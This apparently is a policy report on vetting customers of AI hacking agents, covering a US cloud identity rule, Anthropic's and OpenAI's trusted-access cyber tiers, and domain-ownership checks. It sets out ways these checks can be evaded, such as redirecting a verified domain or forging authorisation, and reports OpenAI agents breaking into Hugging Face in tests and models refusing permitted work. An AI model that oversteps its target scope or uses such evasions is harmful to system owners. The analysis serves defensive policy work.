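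Free agents are not perfect substitutes for hosted products, though, because users have to find a server, connect a model and keep the software running themselves. That is easy for experienced attackers but harder for unskilled ones, who would gain most from a hosted product. Vetting should therefore help more when the paid product is much easier to use or more capable than the free ones.

ITIF also objects on privacy grounds. Customers would have to hand over sensitive information, often as scans of paper documents, and hackers might target providers to steal it. Other people can also want the records for other purposes. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition notes that the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, had argued for reading the cloud proposal to cover a broad range of internet services. The studios were presumably more concerned about copyright infringement than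 hacking.

A vendor can limit this risk by checking an ID document and then deleting the copy, keeping only the name and a record of the check. The Commerce Department dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers after respondents objected, because it decided that collecting them would be burdensome and wasn't needed to verify identity. A hacking agent vendor's reports contain working exploits for its customers' systems, which may be more dangerous records than ID scans, so the vendor needs strong security whether or not it checks IDs.

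Vetting also shuts out some honest people more than others. A student has no registered company, an independent researcher may have no employer to confirm their role, and a self-taught tester may have no certificate. All three are common in security research. The 5% error rate in the worked example would probably affect mostly people like them, while large companies would pass easily. Vendors can avoid some of this harm by accepting several kinds of evidence. A university could vouch for a student, and a researcher could point to published work. Vendors could also let unvetted people practise on systems the vendors provide.

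People in disfavoured countries have fewer ways around the problem. OpenAI's check accepts IDs only from countries OpenAI supports, and Forrester expects that one purpose of the check is to block developers from hostile countries. Sanctions law sometimes requires a company to ban a whole country, but when it doesn't, such a ban is a crude tool. A Western vendor's ban on China would affect every honest tester there without affecting VAPOR PANDA, a China-linked espionage group that already used a free agent and a Chinese model.

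The Commerce Department's proposal would have partly addressed wrongful rejections by requiring providers to describe how legitimate customers who failed the identity check could seek redress. Appeals cost money, but they address the error that affects the most people.

### The US proposal for cloud customers

The closest thing to a legal model for customer vetting is the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, which began with President Trump's executive order of 19 January 2021. The order responded to foreign hackers who rented servers from American cloud providers, used them briefly and moved on before anyone could investigate. Attacks from these servers also looked domestic.

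The proposal would require each provider to set up a customer identification programme. The provider would collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would then use documents or other evidence to verify the identity of foreign customers and their foreign owners. If it couldn't verify them, it would have to take steps it had planned in advance, such as refusing the account or monitoring it more closely. The rules would cover free trials as well as paid services. Providers would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers checked customers.

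Providers could choose methods to suit their risks and apply for an exemption if they had a good programme against abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* recommends that providers form a consortium to do this.

SC Media's *Stronger foreign cyberattack defenses for cloud services sought* reports that some industry executives supported the rule. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted the department to withdraw it, arguing that providers can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, and that the definition of a cloud service was broad enough to cover blogging platforms and online storage. It also said that, three years after the executive order, there was still no reliable data on which services criminals used, how much harm resulted or how much identity checks would reduce it. The coalition's members would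 have had to pay for the checks, but it was right that this evidence was missing, and the same evidence is missing for hacking agents.

ITIF doubted that the rule would stop capable attackers. It cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used valid accounts and kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. ITIF also expected foreign customers to move to providers outside the US.

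Some of these objections apply less to vendors of hacking agents. Most people who rent a server want to do something harmless with it, while every customer of a hacking agent wants to break into something. Vetting these customers would therefore affect far fewer people, and the reason for it would be more obvious. A vendor that checks all of its customers also doesn't need to work out which ones are foreign. ITIF argued that banks can file useful reports on suspicious customers because they see the transactions, whereas cloud providers generally can't see what customers do. The vendor of a hosted agent is more like a bank, because it sees the whole attack.

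Hacking agents would be harder to define, because a rule broad enough to include general tools such as Cairn might also cover ordinary coding assistants.

The cloud proposal probably would not have covered most hosted hacking agents. It applied to services that let customers run software they choose, and customers of a hosted agent run only the vendor's software. It could have mattered more for free agents, because attackers often run them on rented servers. A cloud provider that knew who had rented a server could help investigators identify the attacker, but only if the rule covered that provider.

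The department closed its consultation on 29 April 2024 and appears to have taken the proposal no further. *Executive order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology rules, lists no later events and gives the status as "processing consultation". *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a similar database, classes the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

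A newer US rule does require some companies to know about their cloud customers, but for a different purpose. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to supply advanced AI chips if they know the chips will go to certain data centres. These are data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

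The US Commerce Department wants to stop companies from remotely using chips they could not lawfully import, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A data centre therefore has to find out where its large customers are based. The rule doesn't require it to check whether they intend to hack anyone, and a small customer running a hacking agent would fall far below the rule's threshold.

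### Who should set the standard?

The market for exploits, techniques that take advantage of software flaws, gives some idea of what happens when sellers share no standard for vetting buyers. IRIS C2, based in Virginia, advertises payments of $10,000 to $7 million for exploits. Its operator, Jacob Wohl, told Krebs on Security (2026) that the company started in penetration testing and now focuses on selling phone-hacking services to the government.

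Krebs on Security used public records to trace the company's website to Calvexa Group, and then to an address occupied by Jack Burkman, a lobbyist and Wohl's longtime associate. Both men pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in Ohio in 2022. Politico had earlier reported that they ran another company under false names. Calvexa was registered as a federal contractor but did not appear to have any direct government contracts. Wohl mentioned federal work but would not give details. He said Burkman was not involved in running IRIS C2 day to day.

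None of this shows that IRIS C2 has misused an exploit. But a researcher who checked only the company's registration would have found a real business with an official contractor listing. A reporter learned who was behind it after a tip from someone at a conference prompted a search. A researcher who did the same search would have to decide whether a fraud conviction should rule out a sale. One who refused to sell would lose the money, and another researcher might sell anyway.

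Vendors of hacking agents face the same pressure if vetting is voluntary. In the worked example, the strict vendor turns away 499 honest applicants. If each would have bought one $4,000 test, the vendor loses nearly $2 million in sales. A lax competitor can win those customers, along with some of the attackers. The people whose systems are attacked have no say because they are not customers of either company.

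Some buyers prefer a careful vendor. A bank that needs a test report for its auditors is unlikely to choose a vendor known for attacking strangers. Other networks can also block a lax vendor's servers. Guidance from the US NSA and its partner agencies recommends similar treatment for hosting companies that tolerate criminals. Blocking malicious traffic from these hosts makes them less useful and forces criminals onto legitimate providers. The agencies also warn defenders to consider the effect on legitimate services. Blocking a lax vendor could likewise push its worst customers towards strict vendors, which helps only if the strict vendors can recognise them.

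A model developer could instead require vetting in its contracts with vendors that use its model. One requirement could cover many vendors, including those in other countries, and the developer could change it quickly as attackers adapt. OpenAI already recommends "knowing your customer" to businesses that build on its models, according to IT Brew, but a recommendation does little to restrain a vendor that profits from ignoring it. For a contract to work, the developer would need to audit vendors' checks, cut off vendors that fail to carry them out, and extend the requirement to resellers.

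Competition also weakens the contracts between model developers and vendors. A vendor that dislikes one developer's terms can use another developer's model, or download an open one and run it without any developer's oversight. This matters less while the best hosted models are clearly better at hacking than open ones, because a vendor that switched to an open model would be selling a weaker product. If open models catch up, developers will lose most of their leverage over vendors.

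A law requiring customer checks would remove the lax vendor's advantage within one country. It could also protect vendors that make reasonable checks from penalties if a customer deceives them, which contracts cannot do. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for this kind of protection in the cloud rule. But a national law would not reach free software or, in most cases, foreign vendors. Compliance costs would also be hardest on small companies and might drive them out, leaving the market to a few large ones.

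Penalties could also make vetting less accurate. The coalition warned that, without clear guidance, providers would collect more information than the rule required, out of caution. A vendor of hacking agents that could be fined for admitting an attacker, but not for refusing a student, might refuse anyone unusual. A good law would have to guard against both errors by punishing careless vendors and giving rejected applicants a review. It could also require vendors to report how many applicants they refuse, how many succeed on appeal and how many customers they later ban. Those figures would replace most of the guesses in the worked example with evidence, though not the one about displacement.

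## How do AI model developers decide who gets hacking capabilities?

Anthropic and OpenAI block most advanced hacking work on their general AI models but relax those limits for customers they have vetted. These trusted-access programmes affect vendors as well as individual testers, because a vendor that wants a less restricted model has to accept the developer's rules on what it may sell.

Developers train models to decline some tasks, and they run classifiers, separate programs that block requests or answers that look like part of an attack. A developer can switch off some classifiers for a verified customer, but the model may still decline. If it does, the customer needs a different model that the developer has trained to refuse less.

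### How the two programmes developed

Anthropic began with about 50 chosen organisations. In April 2026 its Project Glasswing gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, so they could search their own software for flaws. Microsoft, Nvidia and Google were among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations. Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first had a single level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models.

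OpenAI relied on identity checks from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February in which individuals could verify their identity and some research teams could ask for more permissive models. In April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also gave a smaller vetted group access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could analyse compiled software without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this plan with Anthropic's narrower release of Mythos.

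By autumn, each company had moved towards the other's position. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded the Cyber Verification Program to three tiers and included Mythos in all of them, so an independent researcher who passes an ID check can now use a model family that Anthropic once reserved for Glasswing partners.

OpenAI became more cautious as its models improved. In September it said that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" cyber capability on the company's own risk scale. Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November, it offered the model to only a small number of approved customers.

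### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's current rules are in *Cyber Verification Program*, its help page for applicants. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Organisations and individuals on paid plans can apply. An individual must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

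Red Team Access covers penetration tests and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, and each can have up to 75 users. The evidence depends on the applicant:

- A security firm needs one proof in its own name, such as a CREST accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue.
- A smaller testing firm without such a proof must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two certified testers. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
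- A company's in-house team needs proof of an established security programme, such as a current audit certificate, and evidence of the team's skill. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry or with the issuer, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These requirements would slow down an ordinary criminal with a newly registered company, but not a state with a long-standing front company. Credit for finding a CVE (a publicly catalogued software flaw) may be the weakest proof on Anthropic's list, because AI models have made flaws much easier to find.

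Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer systems. Each organisation can have up to 25 users. It must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Anthropic does not name the agency involved or say whether the government can veto an applicant. For current models, Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review.

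Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

Anthropic also sets account security rules, which address the stolen accounts and AI access tokens that earlier attackers used. Applicants for the two higher tiers must attest that they run background checks, control the devices their testers use, restrict outbound network traffic and use login methods that resist phishing. Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for some of these controls and enforces others in software. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until it removes the extra users.

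Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, for Defense Access on 15 December 2026. Customers will have to use credentials that expire quickly, so a thief will have less time to use a stolen one.

Members must normally let Anthropic keep records of their use, so that it can look for misuse and have staff review automated warnings. Organisations that already have an exemption for certain powerful models can do internal work without data retention. If one of them misused its access, Anthropic would have few or no stored conversations to examine. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control, which might satisfy customers with confidential data while preserving the evidence.

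### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

In August 2026 OpenAI divided its programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing and exploit development. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that Blue removes some of the screening applied to a general model, while Red adds models trained to refuse fewer requests.

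OpenAI compared its access levels using requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of them, according to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%, or 2% with Blue access. Blue access therefore adds little for penetration testers who need these techniques, though it may still help a great deal with defensive tasks, which the test did not cover.

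The gap between Blue and Red has since widened for the newest models. OpenAI's current overview of Daybreak shows that Blue members get the standard safeguards on Astra and on the 6.1 and 6.2 models, while Red members get fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working to extend the relaxed version of Astra to Blue. GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval in addition to Red membership.

Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. A company called Persona runs the identity check, which includes a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

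Individuals also need a physical security key, a small device that holds a secret and never releases it. When the user logs in, the website sends a random challenge, the key signs it with the secret, and the website checks the signature. The signature works only for the real site's address, so a fake login page can't reuse it. OpenAI rejects passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager for this purpose, because someone could copy them. OpenAI extended the deadline for existing members to comply from 1 September to 1 October.

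A security key makes a verified account much harder to hijack, but it doesn't stop the owner from misusing it. Honest users may also lose their accounts permanently if they lose every sign-in method and recovery key, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide.

Organisations follow a separate process. Those using GPT-6 Cyber through the API must connect from approved network addresses, so someone who stole an API key would also need to get inside the customer's network.

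| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Defense Access | Blue |
| Penetration testing | Red Team Access, for up to 75 users | Red |
| Most restricted access | Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, with US government involvement in the review | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval |
| What individuals can get | Defense Access | Blue, apart from rare exceptions |
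| Account security | Multi-factor login for all, with stricter rules for higher tiers | A hardware key for individuals, with separate rules for organisations |
| Data retention | Required, with exemptions | A separate setting, and approval does not include an exemption |
| Permission to test each target | In-house and government red teams confirm that they obtain it | The user is responsible for having it |
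| Use in products and services for customers | Separate approval for each one | Through the partner programme |

### Who checks the target?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules do not require members to prove permission for each target. Anthropic asks in-house teams applying for Red Team Access to confirm that they authorise their tests in advance, but not to submit each authorisation. OpenAI tells members to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and makes them responsible for staying within the approved scope.

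Both companies would therefore probably admit an accredited consultant who starts work before a client has signed, and their records of the attack might not show that the consultant lacked permission. Specialized Access comes closest to checking for permission, because applicants have to show authority to test critical systems. But that evidence covers only the type of system, so a firm with permission to test one power company could still attack another.

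OpenAI has tried to reduce a different risk, that an agent strays from the target its user chose. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set". Such training might have prevented an accident like the WorkOS breach.

OpenAI had its own reason to work on this, because its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during internal tests in 2026. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the tests and believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Red members also work with some safeguards relaxed, so they depend more on the model itself to stay within limits.

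### What vendors may build

A vendor that gets into one of these programmes can use the relaxed model on its own systems but needs further permission to use it for customers. Anthropic calls use for customers "external use" and requires approval for each service or product. Its rules depend on who operates the model.

In a managed service, the vendor's staff use Claude and review the results before the customer sees them. The customer never writes instructions for the model or reads its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for these services and aims to answer in about a week. It asks applicants how the service runs, who operates the model, what customers receive, and which company officer will sign off.

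In a constrained product, customers use the vendor's software themselves but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. In October 2026, Anthropic was not reviewing applications for any products. By December it had opened applications for constrained products, but only for defensive work under Defense Access and with data retention on. It had not opened them for unconstrained products, which include any product where customers can write their own instructions.

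These rules leave little room for a self-service hacking agent. A product like XBOW's former Pentest On-Demand might meet the definition of a constrained product, but Defense Access doesn't cover penetration testing. A new vendor that wants Claude with Red Team Access would have to run the test as a managed service, with its own staff operating the model, even though self-service testing was meant to remove the need for such staff.

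Vendors have some ways around this restriction. They can build on Anthropic's general models, although the standard safeguards block most offensive work. Organisations that joined before October keep their earlier terms for the models they already used, so some older members may have different permissions. Anthropic also lets users of some outside platforms, such as coding tools, apply for Defense or Red Team Access themselves and link it to their account there. Anthropic then vets the end user directly, instead of approving a reseller whose customers it does not know.

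OpenAI's August 2026 contract terms let a member use the programme only for its own staff. Members may not share or sell access without OpenAI's "express prior written consent". OpenAI's current overview also rules out resale and use in customer-facing products, and directs vendors to a separate partner programme.

OpenAI launched its Daybreak Cyber partner programme in June. Before then, approved organisations had mainly used OpenAI's cyber models on systems they owned or had permission to test, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Partners can now use the model to run managed services, or build it into products that offer limited workflows and selected outputs, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program*.

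These categories resemble Anthropic's, but OpenAI appears to allow more offensive work. Pipeline, a trade publication that reprinted OpenAI's announcement, says partners can use either Blue or Red and that their work can include penetration testing. If OpenAI accepts the vendor of a hacking agent as a partner, the vendor may therefore be able to use a less restricted OpenAI model in a product that its customers operate. OpenAI invites companies to express interest and contacts those it considers a good fit.

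Escape, a company that sells AI-powered security testing, joined both programmes and announced this as good news for its research. Under both programmes' general rules, membership alone would not entitle Escape to offer the relaxed models to its customers.

OpenAI's August terms also shift much of the financial risk to members. If someone uses a member's approved credentials in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the member has to cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the member's liability don't apply. If a customer lied to a vendor on these terms about a target, the vendor could owe OpenAI money and have only the customer's promise to repay it. That gives the vendor a strong reason to check its customers, even if OpenAI never tells it how to do so.

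### Results so far

There is little public information about the results. Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations by June, and OpenAI had announced a goal of thousands of individual members. Neither company's programme pages give the number of applicants, the share rejected or the number later removed. Without those figures, outsiders cannot estimate how often the companies' checks go wrong.

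Reviews can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security website, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon, under the earlier version of the programme. Anthropic aims to finish reviews for Red Team Access in two weeks, but they now take longer because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

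OpenAI's own checks have failed at least once. It corrected a technical problem in its verification process and removed some individuals' Blue access as a result. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so someone wrongly rejected may never learn why.

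Approved members still have legitimate work blocked. Anthropic warns that its models may refuse permitted work in every tier. OpenAI warned before releasing Astra that its safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, and acknowledged that its limits would prevent some useful defensive work.

The programme pages report no abuse by approved members. The vetting may be keeping attackers out, but the developers could also have missed abuse or dealt with it privately.

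The benefits to defenders are easier to see, though they have limits. Glasswing partners found thousands of serious flaws in two months. In October, however, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A flaw that a defender has found remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

### Should private companies choose who may defend themselves?

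A company that controls access to the best defensive tools also decides whose systems get the best protection. OpenAI tried to answer this concern early. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised clear, objective criteria and more automated decisions.

OpenAI has only partly kept to that approach. Individuals applying for Blue can follow a published checklist, but meeting its requirements doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favours organisations that are already important. Anthropic publishes more specific evidence requirements for its offensive tier, but meeting them doesn't guarantee admission either.

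*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that restricted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the open-source projects they depend on have no such budgets. The early membership gives this some support. Of the 17 companies that OpenAI named in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), eight were banks or other financial firms, and most of the rest were established technology or security companies.

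Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded with money and free services. Anthropic offers open-source projects free regular security scans and lets their maintainers apply for Defense Access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. These measures help with cost, but not for a skilled independent tester who needs an offensive model, because both companies reserve access to those models for organisations.

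Access also depends on where a defender works. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone will divert the capability, and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

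These rules make sense because even an honest security company may have to obey a government that wants its tools. But they can also exclude a hospital or water company because of the country it is in. The US government is involved in Anthropic's top tier, so a foreign operator that needs testing at that level, such as a European power grid company, has to satisfy both Anthropic and the US government.

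Developers have responded by widening access among allied countries. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that the organisations added in June came from 15 countries. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible for Specialized Access, including some abroad. OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government in September to help protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says NATO has used its models to process up to 300 billion tokens a month. Wider access answers part of the criticism but does little for defenders in countries outside these alliances.

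### What open-weight models change

The checks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes do not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and retrain to refuse fewer requests. Attackers who used Cairn have already turned to such a model.

OpenAI expected this problem when it started. In February it wrote that many models with strong cyber capabilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and that it wanted defenders to benefit first. In October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called the period before such capabilities spread "a defender's window". On this view, restricting access gives defenders time to prepare.

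The value of that time depends on how fast defenders can repair the flaws they find. Suppose open-weight models take six months to match a restricted model, and in that time approved defenders find 10,000 flaws and can repair 1,000 a month. When attackers get an equally good model, defenders will have repaired 6,000 flaws and 4,000 will remain. If defenders had found 20,000 flaws, they would still have repaired only 6,000. Faster repairs, or a longer delay before attackers catch up, would help more than finding more flaws.

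Each new restricted model can give approved customers another head start. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April and GPT-6 Cyber in November, so its approved customers did not have to rely on the first model while others caught up. Approved defenders can keep this advantage as long as the leading developers stay ahead of open-weight models. But attackers' models also improve, so defenders who can't get into the programmes face better attacks each year without the best tools.

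A restricted model like GPT-6 Cyber could be especially valuable to someone looking for unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The ARTEX campaigns, however, mostly exploited known weaknesses. Attackers can do that with models they already have, so restricting the strongest models would probably have prevented few of those break-ins.

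## Can a vendor verify that a customer may attack the target?

Anthropic and OpenAI leave members of their trusted-access programmes responsible for having permission to attack each target. A vendor that wants proof of permission has to collect it itself. The usual method is a domain check, in which the customer shows control of a website's address by changing something that a stranger could not. This often takes an honest owner only minutes, and it stops a customer who names somebody else's site. But it can pass a customer who lacks permission to attack some of the systems behind the domain, and it can fail one who has permission but does not control the domain.

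### How a domain check works

Companies that issue security certificates for websites use domain checks to make sure that each certificate goes to the site's real operator. Sahib (2026), in *Domain Control Validation using DNS*, describes the method and its weak points for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. For a test of example.com, the check has four steps:

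1. The vendor generates a token, which is a long random string, and links it to the customer's account and to example.com.
2. The customer puts the token somewhere that only the domain's operator can write. This can be a file on the web server or an entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that turns names into numerical addresses. DNS can also hold short notes, called TXT records.
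3. The vendor requests the file or looks up the record.
4. If the token matches, the vendor marks the domain as verified and allows the test.

The token does not have to stay secret, and anyone can read it once it is in DNS. The vendor generates a new random token, so if it later appears in the domain's records, someone who can edit those records must have put it there. A token of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so nobody will match it by luck.

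Sahib lists several ways the check can still fail. A bug in the vendor's software might let one customer use a token issued to another. An attacker who can tamper with network traffic might send the vendor a forged DNS answer. An administrator might add a record by mistake.

Mistakes by administrators may matter most for hacking agents. IT departments routinely add TXT records for email and analytics services, so a dishonest colleague or contractor could ask them to add one for a hacking agent. Sahib recommends naming the service in the record's label. An administrator would then see which company the record is for, but might not realise that it lets the company attack the site. Adding the word "pentest" to the label would make that clearer.

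### The check at AWS

AWS Security Agent, a hosted hacking agent from Amazon's cloud business, attacks only verified domains. According to AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*, the customer enters a domain name, such as billing.example.com, and chooses a verification method. For a DNS check, AWS supplies a TXT record for the customer to add. If the customer manages the domain's DNS in the same AWS account, one click adds the record and completes the check. For a file check, the customer saves a token at a fixed path on the web server, and AWS fetches it over an encrypted connection. The customer does not need to verify other domains that the application merely uses.

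Both methods automatically cover subdomains, so a customer who verifies example.com can also test api.example.com and billing.example.com. This saves a large company from adding dozens of records, but a file on the main website doesn't prove that the customer controls the subdomains. An outside agency that runs only the public website at example.com could place the file there and, under AWS's rule, test billing.example.com, even if it has nothing to do with that subdomain. A DNS record is better evidence because whoever edits a domain's records can usually decide where its subdomains point.

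Sahib warns about this kind of confusion and recommends that services state clearly how much of a domain a record covers. Akamai, which delivers websites for other companies, describes one solution in *Validation scope*. Its customers choose whether a check covers a single name, all the names one level below it, or the whole domain. A vendor of hacking agents could offer the same choice and make the single name the default.

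AWS has a separate rule for tests inside a virtual private cloud (VPC), a customer's closed-off network on AWS. It checks that the name the customer entered leads to an address in a private range, and it covers only that exact name. Organisations reuse the same private ranges, and traffic cannot reach them across the open internet, so the agent cannot hit a random stranger this way. But the check does not establish who runs the machine at that address. If two companies have linked their private networks, one might be able to enter the name of the other's server.

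A customer who has permission but cannot complete any of these checks can ask AWS support for manual verification. The request must explain the business purpose and why the customer is authorised. AWS's instructions don't specify any documents, such as a signed letter from the owner. The manual route is necessary, but dishonest customers would also try it, and forging a letter is much easier than placing a token on someone else's server. AWS could guard against this by contacting the owner using contact details it found independently.

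### What other vendors ask for

Aikido requires customers to prove that they control the domains in a test's scope. It accepts a TXT record, an uploaded file or a CNAME record, which makes one name an alias for another. Pensar's *Verifying Domains* describes a TXT record as the only method for the company's hosted product. Pensar starts reconnaissance of the domain as soon as the check succeeds.

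XBOW's test was also available through Vanta, which sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits. DeLange's *Vanta & X Bow* tells the customer to "verify you are the owner of the website" and consent to the test. The instructions describe no technical check, so the customer only states that they own the website. Cobalt, another testing company, agrees on the scope, targets and logins for its autonomous tests in advance.

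| Product | What the customer does | Kind of check | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Security Agent | Adds a DNS record or file, uses a private address, or asks support for an exception | Technical, with a manual exception | December 2026 |
| Aikido | Adds a DNS record or file | Technical | December 2026 |
| Pensar, hosted | Adds a DNS record | Technical | December 2026 |
| Strix, hosted | Adds a DNS record or file | Technical | December 2026 |
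| Cobalt, autonomous test | Agrees scope and targets in advance | Agreement | December 2026 |
| XBOW, sold directly | Speaks to sales staff and marks the domains to attack | Set-up guides describe no technical ownership check | December 2026 |
| XBOW, through Vanta | States that they own the site and consent | Ticked box | November 2025 |
| Pensar Apex, self-hosted | Accepts the terms by running the software | Terms only | December 2026 |
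| pentest-ai, self-hosted | Accepts the terms by installing the software | Terms only | May 2026 |

A ticked box confirming authorisation gives the vendor a written statement to use against a customer who lied, and it may make an impatient consultant reconsider. But it doesn't stop a customer who is willing to lie. In *AI Pentesting*, a post on Aikido's blog, Shah argues that vendors must enforce authorisation technically and not rely on what users declare, because otherwise the platform "becomes a general attack tool". Aikido gains from a rule that its own product already meets, but the argument is sound for any hosted product that strangers can sign up to use.

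### Control without permission

A DNS check proves that the customer controls a domain name, but not the machine the agent will attack. Anyone can register a domain, pass the check, and then point the domain at a stranger's server. A file check is harder to cheat because the server has to return the token, but the customer can still redirect the domain afterwards. To prevent this, the vendor has to look up the address again during the test and stop if the domain now points to an unchecked machine. Large websites change addresses for ordinary reasons, so the vendor also needs a quick way to check the new machine.

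The same problem can arise when the customer is honest. A company's help pages may appear at help.example.com but run on the servers of a firm that sells help-desk software. The company controls the name and can pass a check that covers all its subdomains, but it cannot consent to an attack on the software firm. Similarly, when one server hosts many customers' websites, the owner of one site can agree to a test of that site, but an agent that breaks into the server itself can reach all the others.

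Some tests are designed to spread beyond the original target. In XBOW's Deep setting, the agent treats a flaw as an entry point, logs in to other services with any passwords it has captured, and moves into neighbouring parts of the network. XBOW tells customers to use Deep only if they have explicit authorisation for activity across systems, but a token on the original website is not evidence of that authorisation.

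Even when one organisation owns everything, someone who can post a token may lack the authority to approve an attack. A junior administrator, for example, may be able to edit the company's DNS records but have no authority over its payment system. Organisations also disagree about who has authority. CodeAnt AI, a security vendor that publishes a template authorisation letter, cites the 2019 arrest of two testers from Coalfire. Iowa's state court administration had hired them to test the security of court buildings, but when they entered a county courthouse at night, the county disputed the state's right to allow it. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. No technical check would have settled which public body could authorise the test.

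Some customers want to test a range of IP addresses instead of a named website, and a range often has no obvious place to post a token. Public registries show who holds each block of addresses, but for rented servers that is usually the cloud company. Cloud companies also reassign addresses, so one that belongs to the customer today may belong to someone else a few days later. Typing errors can also be serious, because a customer who types 203.0.113.0/16 instead of 203.0.113.0/24 names 65,536 addresses instead of 256.

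Domain checks are least useful on internal networks, where many machines have no public name. Some services test these networks without an allowlist, which is a list of the only systems an agent may touch. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* puts everything on the client's network in scope unless the client excludes it. This suits a client who wants to find forgotten machines, but it also puts a supplier's equipment on the client's premises in scope until somebody excludes it.

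### Permission without control

Consultants have permission to test their clients' systems but usually cannot edit the clients' DNS records. Some owners also publish standing permission for outsiders to test their systems, and those testers have no control over the domain. A vendor that insists on a token would turn away both groups unless the owner helped.

Human testers have traditionally relied on paperwork. NCC Group's *Example Authorisation Form* asks the client to list the IP ranges, web addresses and test accounts before work starts, and cites computer-crime laws in Australia, Singapore and Japan as the reason. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the PTES testing guide, warns that testers who skip this preparation risk "legal troubles". Unlike a token, a signed form can record who approved the test and which methods they allowed, but it is weaker as evidence of who signed it unless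 the tester already knows the client.

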